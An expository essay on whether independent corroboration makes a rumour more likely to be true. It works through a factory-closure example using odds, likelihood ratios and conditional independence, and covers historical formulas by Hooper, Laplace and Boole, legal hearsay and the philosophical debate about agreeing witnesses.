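# Whether independent corroboration makes a rumour more likely to be true, and how to judge whether sources are independent

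## What a rumour is and how a report counts as evidence

A rumour is an unverified claim that people pass on, usually without knowing first-hand whether it is true. Some rumours turn out to be true. People who hear a rumour can seldom check it directly, so they often judge it by whether other people say the same thing. Philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, a field called epistemology, ask how strongly such agreement supports a rumour. Journalists, historians and intelligence analysts face the same question in their work.

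Suppose that three colleagues at a factory each tell a fourth that the factory will close. The first may have seen a letter ending the lease, the second may have talked to a supplier whose orders have stopped, and the third may work in accounts and know the budget. The listener then has three separate grounds for believing them. Or all three may have heard a driver guess in the canteen that the factory would close, in which case the listener hears the same words but has only the driver's guess to go on.

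Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, describe the same difficulty with two friends who both predict a thunderstorm. They may have reached this conclusion separately, or both may have heard the same radio forecast, and anyone who counts that forecast twice will be too confident. The case is harder to judge if the friends have their own reasons and have also heard the forecast. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a rumour's source becomes more credible when a second, third and fourth source repeat the same story. Goldman answers that it presumably does not, especially if the hearer knows that all of them accepted the rumour uncritically, but the listener in the factory does not know this.

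### Reports, sources and origins

A *report* is one person's or outlet's statement that the claim is true. A *source* is the person, document or outlet that gives the listener a report. The *origin* is the first observation, inference or invention that started a chain of reports. In the factory there are three sources and three reports, but the reports may have three origins, two, or only one, the driver's guess.

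*Corroboration* is the agreement of a further report with one already received. This agreement does not necessarily strengthen the first report, although the word tends to suggest that in everyday speech. A colleague who merely repeats the driver's guess corroborates the others, in the sense defined here, as fully as one who has read the lease.

Pilditch and colleagues distinguish three ways sources can depend on one another, using the example of two doctors who give the same diagnosis. The doctors may have used the same test results, which is *shared evidence*. One may have passed information to the other, which is *conferring*. Or they may have had similar training, a *shared background* that would lead both to make the same mistakes even if they never met or saw the same file. All three can produce the same pattern of agreement, so the pattern alone does not show which one produced it.

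### Is a rumour a kind of testimony?

Philosophers disagree about what people are doing when they pass on a rumour. C.A.J. Coady regards it as a defective form of testimony. He gave two reasons in a 2006 chapter, which Dentith (2013) quotes in *Have You Heard?*. A rumour can arise from the merest speculation, and the person who spreads it often has no competence in the matter and may well know that. If testimony requires some minimum of authority, much rumour is not testimony. Coady also worried that people embellish rumours as they tell them. On this account gossip is less defective, because a gossip usually has first-hand knowledge. This difference is reflected in how people introduce the two, gossip with "Did you know?" and rumour with "Have you heard?"

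Dentith defines a rumour more neutrally, as an unverified proposition that someone has heard and then expresses to someone else. A speaker who says "Have you heard?" is sincerely asking. In one of Dentith's examples, Ewan tells his colleague Amanda a story he has heard about their boss and a former employee at a party. Ewan does not vouch for the story, but he finds it plausible, in the sense that it fits with his other beliefs. Amanda may be able to confirm it or tell him why it cannot be right. Dentith sees this as a form of fact-checking and keeps the term "rumour-mongering" for its malicious counterpart. Building on David Coady's *Rumour Has It* (2006), Dentith argues that a rumour's survival through many such exchanges is some evidence for it.

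A more recent account, Cuonzo's *Finding Truth Behind Backs and Through Grapevines* (2026), defines a rumour as a claim that passes from person to person while nobody takes "epistemic responsibility" for it, meaning that nobody offers clear evidence beyond someone else's word. The disclaimer "I heard that..." is a fairly honest way of admitting this. Cuonzo therefore advises giving rumours a low degree of belief until evidence arrives, although a serious enough danger may still be a good reason to act on one or to warn a colleague.

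Whether the colleague has testified in the full sense matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the factory will close. She may have been more likely to make her report if the factory is closing than if it is not, and how much more likely determines how strong the report is as evidence. C.A.J. Coady's complaints can be restated in these terms. People may spread a story that began as speculation almost as readily when nothing is planned as when something is, which would make the story weak evidence.

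### From a report to a probability

The *prior probability* of a claim is how likely it was before the listener took the report into account. Say the listener knows the trade and the firm's recent history, and puts the chance of closure at 10%.

The arithmetic is easier with *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Here the odds are 0.1 divided by 0.9, or 1 to 9. Richard Jeffrey (2004), in *Subjective Probability*, explains odds through betting. Someone whose odds are 1:9 that there was once life on Mars would consider it fair to bet one dollar to gain nine. Odds of m:n correspond to a probability of m/(m+n), so 1:9 gives one tenth.

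A report's *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a colleague would pass the rumour on to the listener with probability 0.6 if the factory is going to close, and 0.15 if it is not. The first figure is well below 1 because she might never hear of a real plan, or might keep quiet about it. The second is above zero because false rumours also circulate. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.15, which is 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains that doctors use the same quantity for diagnostic tests, where it is the rate of true positives divided by the rate of false positives.

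Bayes' rule, which goes back to an essay by the British cleric Thomas Bayes that appeared after his death, connects the three:

**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

For the factory, the odds after one report are 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, which raises the listener's probability from 10% to 4/13, or about 31%.

Counting cases gives the same answer and shows more clearly why the rule works. Suppose there are 1,000 factories in this position, of which 100 will close and 900 will not. A colleague passes on the rumour in 60 of the first group and 135 of the second. A listener who has heard the rumour must be in one of these 195 factories, and 60 of them, or 31%, are closing. Hearing the report rules out the factories where the colleague said nothing. This leaves 60% of the closing factories but only 15% of the others, so the ratio of closing to surviving factories becomes four times what it was.

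So only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. If a tight-lipped colleague would pass on the rumour with probability 0.04 if it were true and 0.01 if it were false, her report, when she does make one, is as strong evidence as the more talkative colleague's. A colleague who would be equally likely to pass it on in either case has a likelihood ratio of 1, so her report does not change the odds.

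The rule also separates the strength of a report from the listener's resulting belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example using American mortality figures for the year 2000. Learning that a randomly chosen person was 75 or older multiplies the odds that this person died during the year by about ten, but the probability of death rises only from 0.9% to 8.2% because it started so low. Similarly, the colleague's report quadruples the odds of closure but still leaves closure less likely than not. A pessimist who had started at 50% would now be at 80%. The two listeners can agree entirely about the strength of the report and still disagree about how likely closure is, because they started with different probabilities.

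Goldman applies this reasoning to experts and treats an expert's belief in the claim as the evidence. Dentith and Cuonzo both stress that people who pass on a rumour do not always believe it, so in the factory case the evidence is that a colleague tells the rumour. The figures 0.6 and 0.15 therefore have to allow for colleagues who repeat it without being convinced.

### Why plain independence is the wrong test

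When a second colleague brings the same rumour, the listener wants to know whether her report is independent of the first. In the ordinary sense, two events are independent if the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, as with two tosses of a coin. The factory figures show that reports from two good sources are not independent in this sense.

Take two colleagues who have never spoken to each other and who learn about the firm through quite separate channels. Each would pass on the rumour with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.15 if it is false. Before either has said anything, the chance that the second will bring the rumour is 19.5%, the 195 factories in 1,000. Then the first one speaks. The probability of closure is now about 31%, and the chance of hearing the rumour from the second has gone up as well:

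(0.31 × 0.6) + (0.69 × 0.15) ≈ 0.29

So the first report makes the second nearly 50% more likely, although neither colleague has influenced the other. This is because the first report is evidence that the factory will close, and the second colleague is more likely to report a closure if one is coming.

Goldman credits Jeffrey with the general point that sources that are even slightly reliable will fail the test of plain independence, however separate they are. If only the truth of the claim connects two sources, and that truth is still in doubt, they can pass only if at least one of them is as likely to make the report when the claim is false as when it is true. A listener who insisted on plain independence would therefore reject useful witnesses in favour of useless ones.

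What the listener needs is *conditional independence*. Two reports are conditionally independent if, once it is fixed whether the claim is true, one report makes the other neither more nor less probable. Erik Olsson gives the condition in symbols in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. With A for the claim and E₁ and E₂ for the two reports, it comes to two equations:

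P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A)

P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A)

The vertical bar means "given". The first equation covers the case where the claim is true, the second covers the case where it is false, and both must hold. Olsson says the fact "screens off" one testimony from the other. In Goldman's version, any dependency between the two people's beliefs is explained by how each belief depends on the truth of the matter.

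The two colleagues with separate channels meet this condition. The second colleague speaks up about 60% of the factories that are closing and 15% of the rest, whether or not the first has spoken up. The first report raises the chance of a second from 19.5% to 29% only because the listener doesn't know which group the factory belongs to.

In the canteen version, the two reports are not independent. Suppose the factory is not closing but the first colleague says it is. Something must have prompted her, quite possibly the driver, so a second colleague who sat at the same table is now much more than 15% likely to say the same thing. Knowing the truth about the factory does not remove this link, because the two colleagues may both have heard the claim from the driver. Conferring has the same effect. Huemer explains in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* that the independence requirement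 is meant to exclude a witness who asks another what he is going to say and then deliberately says it too.

A high rate of agreement does not prove copying. Careful observers often agree because each is responding to the same fact, while people who repeat one another often agree for reasons that may have nothing to do with that fact. The difference matters when the claim is false. One person's mistake would not make a separate observer more likely to make the same mistake, but someone who relied on that person would be likely to repeat it.

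## Judging what a single rumour is worth

The factory calculation used a prior of 10% and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.15 for the colleague's report. A real listener would have to estimate all three numbers. The estimates would be rough, but making them shows which facts about a rumour matter most.

### Choosing the prior and the likelihood ratio

A claim needs a time limit before it can have a sensible prior. Almost every factory closes eventually, so "the factory will close" is very likely if it means some day and much less likely if it means this year. Ahern and Sosyura set such a limit in *Rumor Has It*, a study of newspaper rumours about company takeovers, by counting a rumour as accurate only if someone made an official bid within a year.

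Once the claim has a time limit, the listener can start with how often comparable factories close in a year, then adjust for what is different about this one, such as a lost customer or a new machine. This estimate must not include the rumour's influence. If the listener says 10% partly because the canteen has been gloomy, and the rumour caused the gloom, the calculation will count the rumour twice.

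It is tempting to skip the prior and ask only whether the person telling the rumour is reliable. The French mathematician Laplace (1820), in *De la probabilité des témoignages*, showed with an urn why this goes wrong. Someone draws one ball from an urn that holds a single white ball and n − 1 black ones, and a witness who is right with probability q announces that it was white. The probability that it really was white is

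q / (q + (1 − q)(n − 1))

With nine black balls and a witness who is right nine times in ten, this is one half. With 999 black balls it is below 1%, even though the witness is just as reliable.

Laplace also considered an urn of numbered tickets, where the result is different. If a witness who sees clearly but sometimes lies announces ticket 47, the chance that 47 was drawn equals the chance that the witness is telling the truth, however many tickets there are. A liar could name any ticket that wasn't drawn and would seldom pick 47, whereas a witness who misreports a black ball can only say "white".

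A rumour's worth therefore depends partly on what else a mistaken colleague might have said. When factory workers are nervous, closure is the obvious false story, so a rumour of closure resembles the white ball example. A rumour about an unlikely buyer for the site is closer to the ticket example. Laplace added that the ticket result fails if the liar has a motive for choosing a particular number, and it would also fail here if the colleague had a reason to name that buyer.

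To work out the likelihood ratio, the listener has to estimate how likely this colleague would be to pass on the rumour if the factory is closing, and how likely if it is not. The second estimate is easier to neglect, but a survey in Bordia and DiFonzo's *Rumors during organizational change* shows why it matters. They questioned employees four times in a manufacturing division that cut its workforce by half. Employees who felt more anxious or uncertain passed on a larger share of the rumours they heard. Those who distrusted management passed rumours on whether or not they felt anxious.

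People in that state will probably also spread false stories more readily. If the chance of hearing the rumour from a colleague rises from 0.15 to 0.3 when nothing is planned, and stays at 0.6 when something is, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2. The listener's probability that the rumour is true is then 18% instead of 31%.

### How often rumours turn out to be true

*It happened to a friend of a friend* (Altay, Claidière and Mercier, 2020) reviewed earlier field studies and concluded that rumours among small groups of soldiers or co-workers about their working lives are nearly always true. One of these studies, *Rumors in War* (Caplow, 1947), found that American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War usually heard and told the same rumour more than once, which gave them repeated chances to correct it.

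Estimates of accuracy are also high for workplace rumours. According to Time magazine, Keith Davis, a management professor who had studied office and factory rumours for twenty years, believed that "well over three-fourths" of company rumours are accurate. The Institute for Public Relations, in *How Employers Can Use Informal Communication to Build Strong Relationships*, gives the accuracy of what employees hear through informal channels as 75% to 90%. That range may be partly based on Davis's work, so it is not clearly independent confirmation.

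DiFonzo and Bordia surveyed employees and interviewed public relations professionals about rumours they had come across at work. Rochester Institute of Technology's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them* summarises the result as "most workplace rumors are 95 percent accurate". This could mean either that 95% of the rumours were true or that 95% of the details in a typical rumour were right.

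By contrast, Altay and colleagues describe the accuracy of rumours after natural disasters as extremely low, because people pass on inflated accounts of the damage. They say the same of rumours during ethnic violence.

Rumours about breaking news on social media seem to fall somewhere in between. In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015) studied 330 Twitter conversations about rumours, most of them from five events that included shootings and a plane crash. Journalists judged that 159 concerned true rumours and 68 false ones, while 103 remained unresolved. About 70% of the resolved cases were true, but the share for the whole sample could be from 48% to 79%, depending on how many of the unresolved ones were true.

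Takeover rumours came true much less often. Ahern and Sosyura found 501 of them from 2000 to 2011 and traced each to the first article that reported it. Only 167 (33%) led to a bid within a year.

Bordia and DiFonzo argue that workplace rumours tend to be accurate because employees want the facts when their jobs depend on them, and often know someone who has them. In the encyclopedia entry *Rumors*, DiFonzo notes that the soldiers in one wartime study could ask their officers whether a rumour was false. People who have just lived through an earthquake want the truth at least as badly, but they may have nobody nearby who knows how many buildings have fallen in the next town.

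Discussion also helps keep rumours accurate. In a laboratory study that DiFonzo describes, rumours passed along a chain of tellers stayed more accurate when each listener could talk with the teller than when discussion was forbidden. But a group can also stop correcting itself. In another study, prison inmates discussed who was informing on them until they reached a consensus, then demanded that everyone accept it. In the press, a sensational story sells copies even if it is wrong, and Ahern and Sosyura found that rumours about large, well-known companies were less likely to come true.

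These findings give some support to David Coady, who argues that the usual arguments against believing rumours are extremely weak. The support is strongest when people are talking about their own workplace, as seems to be the case with a rumour of closure among factory staff. Even then, the listener would be wrong to take Davis's figure of three quarters as the chance of closure.

In *Corporate rumor activity, belief and accuracy*, DiFonzo and Bordia (2002) surveyed heads of communications at large American companies and chief executives of public relations firms about rumours they had experienced. These people are likely to remember a rumour that came true or caused trouble, and to forget one that disappeared within a day. If most of the forgotten rumours were false, the surveys overstate how accurate rumours are.

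Zubiaga and colleagues did not rely on memory, but they chose tweets that many people had shared, so their sample leaves out rumours that few people repeated. Their 330 conversations also covered only 140 separate stories. The median true rumour took about two hours to resolve and the median false one more than fourteen, so a count made on the first evening would have overstated the share of rumours that were true. The takeover study used the most systematic search of the three, but it includes only rumours that a journalist chose to print. It also counts a rumour as false if real negotiations collapsed before anyone announced them.

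An accuracy rate describes rumours that people have already heard, so it corresponds to the listener's probability after the report. Someone who took a 75% accuracy rate as the prior and then multiplied the odds by 4 would count the same report twice and reach 92%.

The accuracy rate also depends on what the rumours were about. Rumours of staff changes may often be true partly because staff changes are common. If a closure has a prior probability of 10%, a rumour of it would need a likelihood ratio of 27 to have a 75% chance of being true. A colleague who would mention a real closure 60% of the time would then have to mention one only about 2% of the time when none was planned, which seems unlikely in a worried workforce.

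### What a rumour loses in retelling

Many rumours pass through several people before they reach the listener. *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, an early attempt to calculate how much credibility is lost along the way, appeared anonymously in the Royal Society's journal in 1699. Historians have since identified its author as the bishop George Hooper, who used money to measure belief. Suppose a messenger reports that a ship worth £1,200 to its owner has arrived safely, and the owner would pay up to £200, a sixth of that sum, to insure against the messenger's being wrong. The news is then worth as much to the owner as a certain £1,000, so the owner has five sixths of full certainty.

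Hooper's Proposition I applies this to a chain. If the second reporter is also worth five sixths, the owner gets five sixths of the five sixths that the first would have given, or 25/36. Every further hand multiplies the certainty again. For k reporters who are each worth p,

**certainty after k hands = pᵏ**

Hooper took 100/106 as an example because it was the present value of money due in a year at 6% interest. A sum due in twelve years was worth about half as much, so a report that had passed through twelve such hands kept about half its certainty. At 100/101 per hand this took 70 hands. Hooper thought written records might do that well, since people can make several copies and keep them in different places. (He had a separate rule for witnesses who report side by side.)

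Laplace's treatment of the same problem allows for mistakes that cancel out. Suppose the message can only be "closing" or "staying open", and the two are equally likely at the start. Each person passes on what they heard with probability p and otherwise reverses it. If two people both reverse the message, the listener hears the truth again. After k hands the message is right whenever the number of reversals is even, and the probability of that is

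**(1 + (2p − 1)ᵏ) / 2**

With p = 100/106, the bracket 2p − 1 is about 0.887, and its twelfth power is about 0.237. The message therefore has about a 62% chance of being right, compared with Hooper's 50%. Hooper's figure is the chance that nobody made a mistake, and the other 12 percentage points are the chance that people made mistakes that cancelled out.

Errors cancel out less often when there are more ways to be wrong. If the rumour names one of ten equally likely months for the closure, Laplace's general formula gives it a 51% chance of being right after passing through twelve hands. As the number of possibilities grows without limit, the formula approaches Hooper's product. Hooper's rule is therefore a reasonable guide for a precise detail, such as a date or a sum of money, but gives too low a probability for a yes-or-no claim.

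The larger fault of Hooper's calculation is that it leaves out the prior, which is how probable the event was before anyone reported it. Hooper says that after twelve hands it is "an equal Lay, whether the Report be true or no", so he reads his certainty as a probability. That probability would fall to about 10% after 40 hands and close to zero after 100, as if a long enough chain could prove a report false. But a hopelessly garbled message is not evidence either way, so the probability should return to the prior as the chain lengthens, as it does in Laplace's formulas.

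In the factory example, a yes-or-no message that is right 62% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6. It raises the listener's estimate of the chance of closure from 10% to only 15%, while Hooper's rule would put it at 50%.

Both models assume that every person in the chain says something. With rumours, people who have heard nothing usually say nothing, and this changes which errors matter. Suppose the first colleague talks to a second one instead of to the listener, with the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.15. The second colleague repeats the story half the time when she has heard it. When she has not, there is a 5% chance that she tells the listener much the same story anyway, through a misunderstanding or a guess of her own. The listener then hears the rumour from her with these probabilities:

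If the factory is closing: (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.05) = 0.32

If it is not: (0.15 × 0.5) + (0.85 × 0.05) ≈ 0.12

The likelihood ratio is now about 2.7, which gives the listener a probability of 23% instead of 31%. A third colleague with the same habits would lower the probability to 17%. The ratio falls because colleagues sometimes tell the story without having heard it. If the second colleague never did this, the ratio would still be 4, even though she keeps quiet half the time.

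A chain of retellings can also pass on a falsehood unchanged. Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a false rumour in a girls' school by implying to several pupils that someone had stolen examination papers. It spread, and they found no sign of distortion. A rumour that is retold accurately is still only as reliable as its origin.

People may repeat a rumour's content accurately but leave out the doubts attached to it. *Heard it through the grapevine* (Amble, 2011) reports a Kellogg School of Management study which found that rumours come to be treated as fact because people fail to pass on how certain they are. "She thinks it might close" can become "it's closing" without anyone meaning to mislead.

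Hooper's rule also doesn't allow for a rumour becoming more credible as it is passed on. A soldier who checks a rumour with an officer before repeating it adds evidence, so his report can be worth more than the one he received. The rule assumes a single line of tellers, but Caplow's soldiers heard the same rumour repeatedly and compared versions.

### Hearsay

For centuries, courts have had to decide how far to trust second-hand statements. In law, hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that what was said is true. American courts exclude it unless an exception applies, chiefly because the other side cannot cross-examine an absent speaker and the jury cannot watch that person testify.

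Many of the exceptions cover situations in which a false statement would be unlikely. A person who calls the police during an attack has a strong reason to name the right attacker, since a wrong name would send the police after someone else. A company also has reasons to keep accurate records. Such circumstances make a statement less likely to be made if it is false, which raises the likelihood ratio and makes the statement stronger evidence.

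Double hearsay is a hearsay statement that contains another, and each layer needs its own exception to the hearsay rule. For example, a government inspector's report may draw on a company's accident form, which records what an eyewitness told a manager. A court that admits the report as a public record still needs separate reasons to accept the form and the eyewitness's words. Even if every layer qualifies for an exception, the whole account may be unreliable. If each of the three people gets the story right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, there is only a 51% chance that all three got it right.

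The listener in the factory has no reason to exclude second-hand reports as a court does. A court can often call the original witness, and excluding weak evidence guards against jurors giving it too much weight. Someone who has to decide this week whether to look for another job may have nothing else to go on, and a likelihood ratio of 2.7 is worth using.

The preference for the original speaker does apply to rumours. Altay and colleagues note that accurate rumours tend to come with a precise source, as in "John told me that Mary was going to be sacked". The listener can then consider what John could know, and John has reason to be careful because people can blame him if he is wrong. A vague "a friend told me" offers neither advantage. It may also hide a longer chain, since the same researchers found in experiments that people tend to leave out links when they retell a rumour.

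### Questions to ask of one report

A rumour's worth depends partly on how the person telling it could know. A colleague in accounts might see a closure coming months ahead, while one on the night shift might hear of it only on the day. If the listener can't think of any way the news could have reached the colleague, the 0.6 is too high. Expertise matters too. Ahern and Sosyura found that takeover rumours were more likely to come true when the journalist was older, had a degree in journalism and specialised in the company's industry.

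A rumour is weak evidence if its source would probably have said the same thing were it false. Someone who predicts every winter that a firm will close, for example, would probably have said so this winter whatever the firm was planning. Details can make a rumour more credible, because a false story is less likely to include them. Takeover articles that named a price or possible bidders were more often right. But people can also invent details. Altay and colleagues quote a false message from March 2020 which claimed that the American president would order a two-week quarantine within 48 to 72 hours, and which credited this to military friends who had just left a briefing.

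Hedging is harder to interpret. In the takeover articles, rumours reported with words such as "maybe" and "appears" were less likely to come true. But Bordia and DiFonzo observe that people trying to find out the facts are more likely to say "I am not sure about this", and that this motive tends to make rumours more accurate. So although a journalist's "maybe" may mean that the evidence is thin, a colleague who says it may simply be honest about her doubts, and the listener can ask her what they are.

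The value of a rumour depends partly on what the teller gains by passing it on. Bordia and DiFonzo describe people who spread rumours to please a listener, to feel better about their own group or to take revenge on an employer. A false story can serve these motives as well as a true one, so they push the likelihood ratio towards 1. People may also hold back bad news to avoid being the one who delivers it. In one experiment, students were less willing to pass on a rumour that their business school would fall in the rankings than one that it would rise. Such reluctance does not in itself make a report stronger evidence. But a report is worth more from a colleague who checks it first, because a false alarm would embarrass her, than from one who enjoys having news to tell.

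## Adding up reports from independent sources

Suppose that a second colleague tells the listener that the factory will close, and that neither colleague got the story from the other or from the driver in the canteen. If their reports are conditionally independent, the listener can multiply. The chance that both colleagues pass on the rumour is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if the factory is closing, and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 if it is not. The first figure is 16 times the second, and 16 is 4 × 4, the product of the two likelihood ratios. The same holds for any number of conditionally independent reports:

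**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of report 1 × likelihood ratio of report 2 × …**

The listener's odds were 1 to 9 before anyone spoke. One report raises them to 4 to 9, or about 31%, a second to 16 to 9, or 64%, and a third to 64 to 9, or about 88%. Counting factories gives the same answer. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 factories will close. With two colleagues, both pass on the rumour in 36 of the 100 factories that will close and in about 20 of the 900 that will not. With three colleagues, all pass it on in about 22 of the closing factories and 3 of the others.

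The probability rises by 21 percentage points with the first report, 33 with the second and 24 with the third. The three reports are equally strong, since each quadruples the odds, and their order does not affect the final probability. Ratios of different sizes also multiply. A ratio of 10 from someone in accounts and a ratio of 2 from an anxious machinist give a combined ratio of 20, which raises the listener's probability from 10% to 69%.

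Multiplication also magnifies any mistake in the estimates. If worry among the workforce lowers each report's likelihood ratio from 4 to 2, three reports raise the listener's probability to 47%, not 88%.

Meijs, in *A Corrective to Bovens and Hartmann's Measure of Coherence*, gives a formula for n equally good witnesses who all say the same thing. With a for the prior, p for the chance of a report if the claim is true and q for its chance if the claim is false, the probability of the claim after n reports is

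**a / (a + (1 − a)(q/p)ⁿ)**

In the factory q/p is one quarter, so each report divides the second term by four.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) point out in *When Are Two Witnesses Better Than One?* that plain independence does not guarantee that two testimonies are better than one, but a condition somewhat weaker than conditional independence does. Olsson (2002) argues in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that if one witness has a tiny influence on another, their agreement has less effect but still has some. If the two colleagues had exchanged a few words, the second report would still have some value, but 64% would be too high.

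### Hooper's rule for witnesses who agree

Hooper had a different rule for reporters who speak side by side, which he called Proposition II. In the example of the £1,200 ship, a reporter worth five sixths leaves £200 in doubt. Another reporter of the same quality secures five sixths of that £200, which leaves about £33, or one thirty-sixth of the whole. Together they give 35/36 of certainty, and a third would bring it to 215/216. For n reporters who are each worth a,

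**certainty = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ**

Hooper used this rule to calculate how separate chains of retelling could offset the certainty a story loses in each one. He calculated that a story might keep only half its certainty after passing through twelve people, but that if ten separate chains of that length delivered the same story, its certainty would be 1023/1024. With twenty chains, he put the odds that the story was true at over two million to one, although his rule gives about one million to one.

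The example of ten half-certain reporters shows a problem with Hooper's rule. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin is right half the time. If ten people do this and all happen to say "yes", they have told the listener nothing, yet the rule makes "yes" almost certain.

The statistician Karl Pearson nevertheless approved of the result and offered a shorter argument for it. He reasoned that the claim is false only if every witness is wrong, which has a chance of (1 − a)ⁿ. Earman replies in *Hume's Abject Failure* that one could argue in the same way that the claim is true only if every witness is right, which has a chance of aⁿ. For two witnesses who each have a 5/6 chance of being right, Pearson's argument gives the claim a 35/36 chance of being true, while the reversed argument gives it 25/36.

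Both arguments leave out the fact that the witnesses agreed. Two independent witnesses who are each right five times in six will both be right in 25 cases out of 36 and both wrong in one. In the other ten, one is right and one is wrong, so on a yes-or-no question they contradict each other. If they agree, only 26 cases remain, and they are right in 25 of them, so the probability that they are right is 25/26. Hooper's rule counts the ten contradictions as successes because at least one witness was right.

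Van Cleve, in *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, quotes the general formula from the nineteenth-century logician George Boole. If the witnesses are right with probabilities p and p′, and they agree, the probability that they are right is

**pp′ / (pp′ + (1 − p)(1 − p′))**

For a particular claim, though, 25/26 is correct only if the claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand. If a witness gives the right answer five times in six, whichever answer is right, their report has a likelihood ratio of 5. If such a witness says that a factory with a 10% chance of closing will close, the probability rises to 36%, and a second such report raises it to 74%.

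Hooper's five sixths, by contrast, was the owner's confidence after hearing one report, so it already includes the prior. The effect of a second report depends on how much of that confidence came from the first. If the owner started at an even chance, each report has a likelihood ratio of 5, and two of them give a probability of 25/26. If the owner started at 10%, the first report must have had a ratio of 45 to reach five sixths, and a second like it would raise the odds to 225 to 1. But if the owner was already five-sixths sure before hearing either report, each has a ratio of 1 and the second adds nothing. Hooper's answer of 35/36 is correct only if the owner started at 5/12.

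Both formulas can fail badly when given the wrong number, as the factory example shows. After hearing either colleague alone, the listener would put the probability of the closure at 31%. The correct figure after hearing both is 64%. Hooper's rule combines the two 31% figures into 52%, and Boole's formula combines them into 16%, which would mean that the colleagues' agreement made the closure less likely.

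### Why agreement on a detail is stronger

Boole's formula covers only questions with two possible answers. Suppose instead that the firm has confirmed the closure, and the listener wants to know which of ten equally likely months it will happen in. Each colleague names the right month 40% of the time. If one says March, there is a 40% chance that March is right. If another independently says March too, the chance rises to 80%.

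To see why, take 1,000 pairs of answers. Both colleagues are right in 160 of them. Both are wrong in 360, but a mistaken colleague has nine wrong months to choose from, so the two pick the same wrong month in only a ninth of these, or 40. They agree 200 times and are right in 160. For n equally likely answers and witnesses who are right with probability r, the chance that two who agree are right is

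**r² / (r² + (1 − r)²/(n − 1))**

A colleague says "March" with probability 0.4 if March is right and 0.6/9, or about 0.07, if it is wrong, so her report has a likelihood ratio of 6. By the same multiplication rule as before, two such independent reports raise the odds from 1 to 9 to 36 to 9, a probability of 80%, and a third raises the probability to 96%.

The philosopher Michael Huemer devised an equivalent formula in 1997. Van Cleve illustrates it with two people who glimpse the last digit of a number plate. If each is right only 30% of the time and they agree, there is a 62% chance that they are right. With a hundred possible answers, the formula gives 95% (van Cleve prints 0.86, apparently by mistake). Witnesses who are usually wrong can therefore make an answer probable by agreeing, as long as they do better than guessing. On a yes-or-no question, where guessing is right half the time,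 agreement between two people who are each right only 30% of the time would lower a claim's probability from 50% to 16%.

The listener should therefore ask how easily two mistaken people could have said the same thing. Olsson compares two witnesses who both name Steve as a robber with two who both say that it was Steve, Martin or David. Each pair agrees completely, but the agreement on Steve alone is more striking. Similarly, two colleagues could easily agree by accident that a factory will close "some time next year", but they are much less likely to name the same Friday by accident.

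All this assumes that mistaken witnesses spread their answers evenly. Suppose that the firm's financial year ends in March, and that half of all mistaken colleagues guess March for that reason whenever another month is correct. A colleague then says "March" 40% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. Two who agree on March raise its probability from 10% to only about 16%. If every mistaken colleague guessed March, their agreement would lower it to 5%. Agreement on a month that nobody has a special reason to guess becomes stronger evidence: when half the mistakes go to March, two colleagues who both say August have about a 91% chance of being right. (Shared wrong answers can also be a sign of copying.)

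The colleagues who guess March may never have spoken to each other, and their reports are still conditionally independent. Roche makes a similar point about witnesses to a crime in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*. If each witness has a strong private reason to accuse Smith and no reason to accuse anyone else, their agreement on Smith is unsurprising, even though they testify independently.

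### Can worthless witnesses support one another?

In 1946 the American philosopher C.I. Lewis described several relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same detailed story. He argued that their agreement makes the story highly probable, even if it was improbable to begin with and each report alone does little to confirm it, because a false witness could have told any of a very large number of other stories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis compared false witnesses agreeing by chance to repeatedly drawing the one white marble from a large lot.

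Lewis was mainly interested in how memories that are weak on their own can support one another. He thought each memory must have some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour, who then held that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, disagreed in 1985. He argued that if witnesses are truly independent, enough agreement among them can be explained only by their telling the truth, even if all of them are known liars.

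The multiplication rule counts against BonJour if "no credibility" means that a report leaves the probability of the claim unchanged. Such a report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying any number of ones gives 1. Huemer proved this for two witnesses who say the same thing, and Olsson extended the proof to witnesses who report different but related facts. In Roche's example, ten suspects are equally likely to be guilty, and twenty witnesses with no credibility all name Smith. The probability that Smith did it stays at 10%.

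Roche, drawing on Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji, argues that if each witness's word is worthless on its own, their agreement is worthless too. This holds even though twenty people seem unlikely to pick the same name by chance, because such witnesses must be very unreliable. Suppose each witness either always tells the truth or always lies, and a liar picks one of the nine innocent suspects at random. One witness's word is then worthless only if he is nine times more likely to be a liar than a truth-teller. For three such witnesses, the chance that all are truthful is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that all three lie and name the same innocent person is 9 in 1,000. So when they agree, the person they name is guilty one time in ten, the same chance as before they spoke.

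BonJour's argument seems persuasive partly because it is easy to imagine witnesses who do better than chance. With ten suspects, a witness who names Smith and is as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 50%, and a second such witness raises it to 90%, even though their word may sound worthless. Van Cleve therefore agrees with BonJour that the witnesses may be wrong more often than they are right, but holds that they must still do better than chance. He adds that agreement counts only if the witnesses actually testified. A colleague who says that "three people in accounts" told her about the closure has given the listener only one report.

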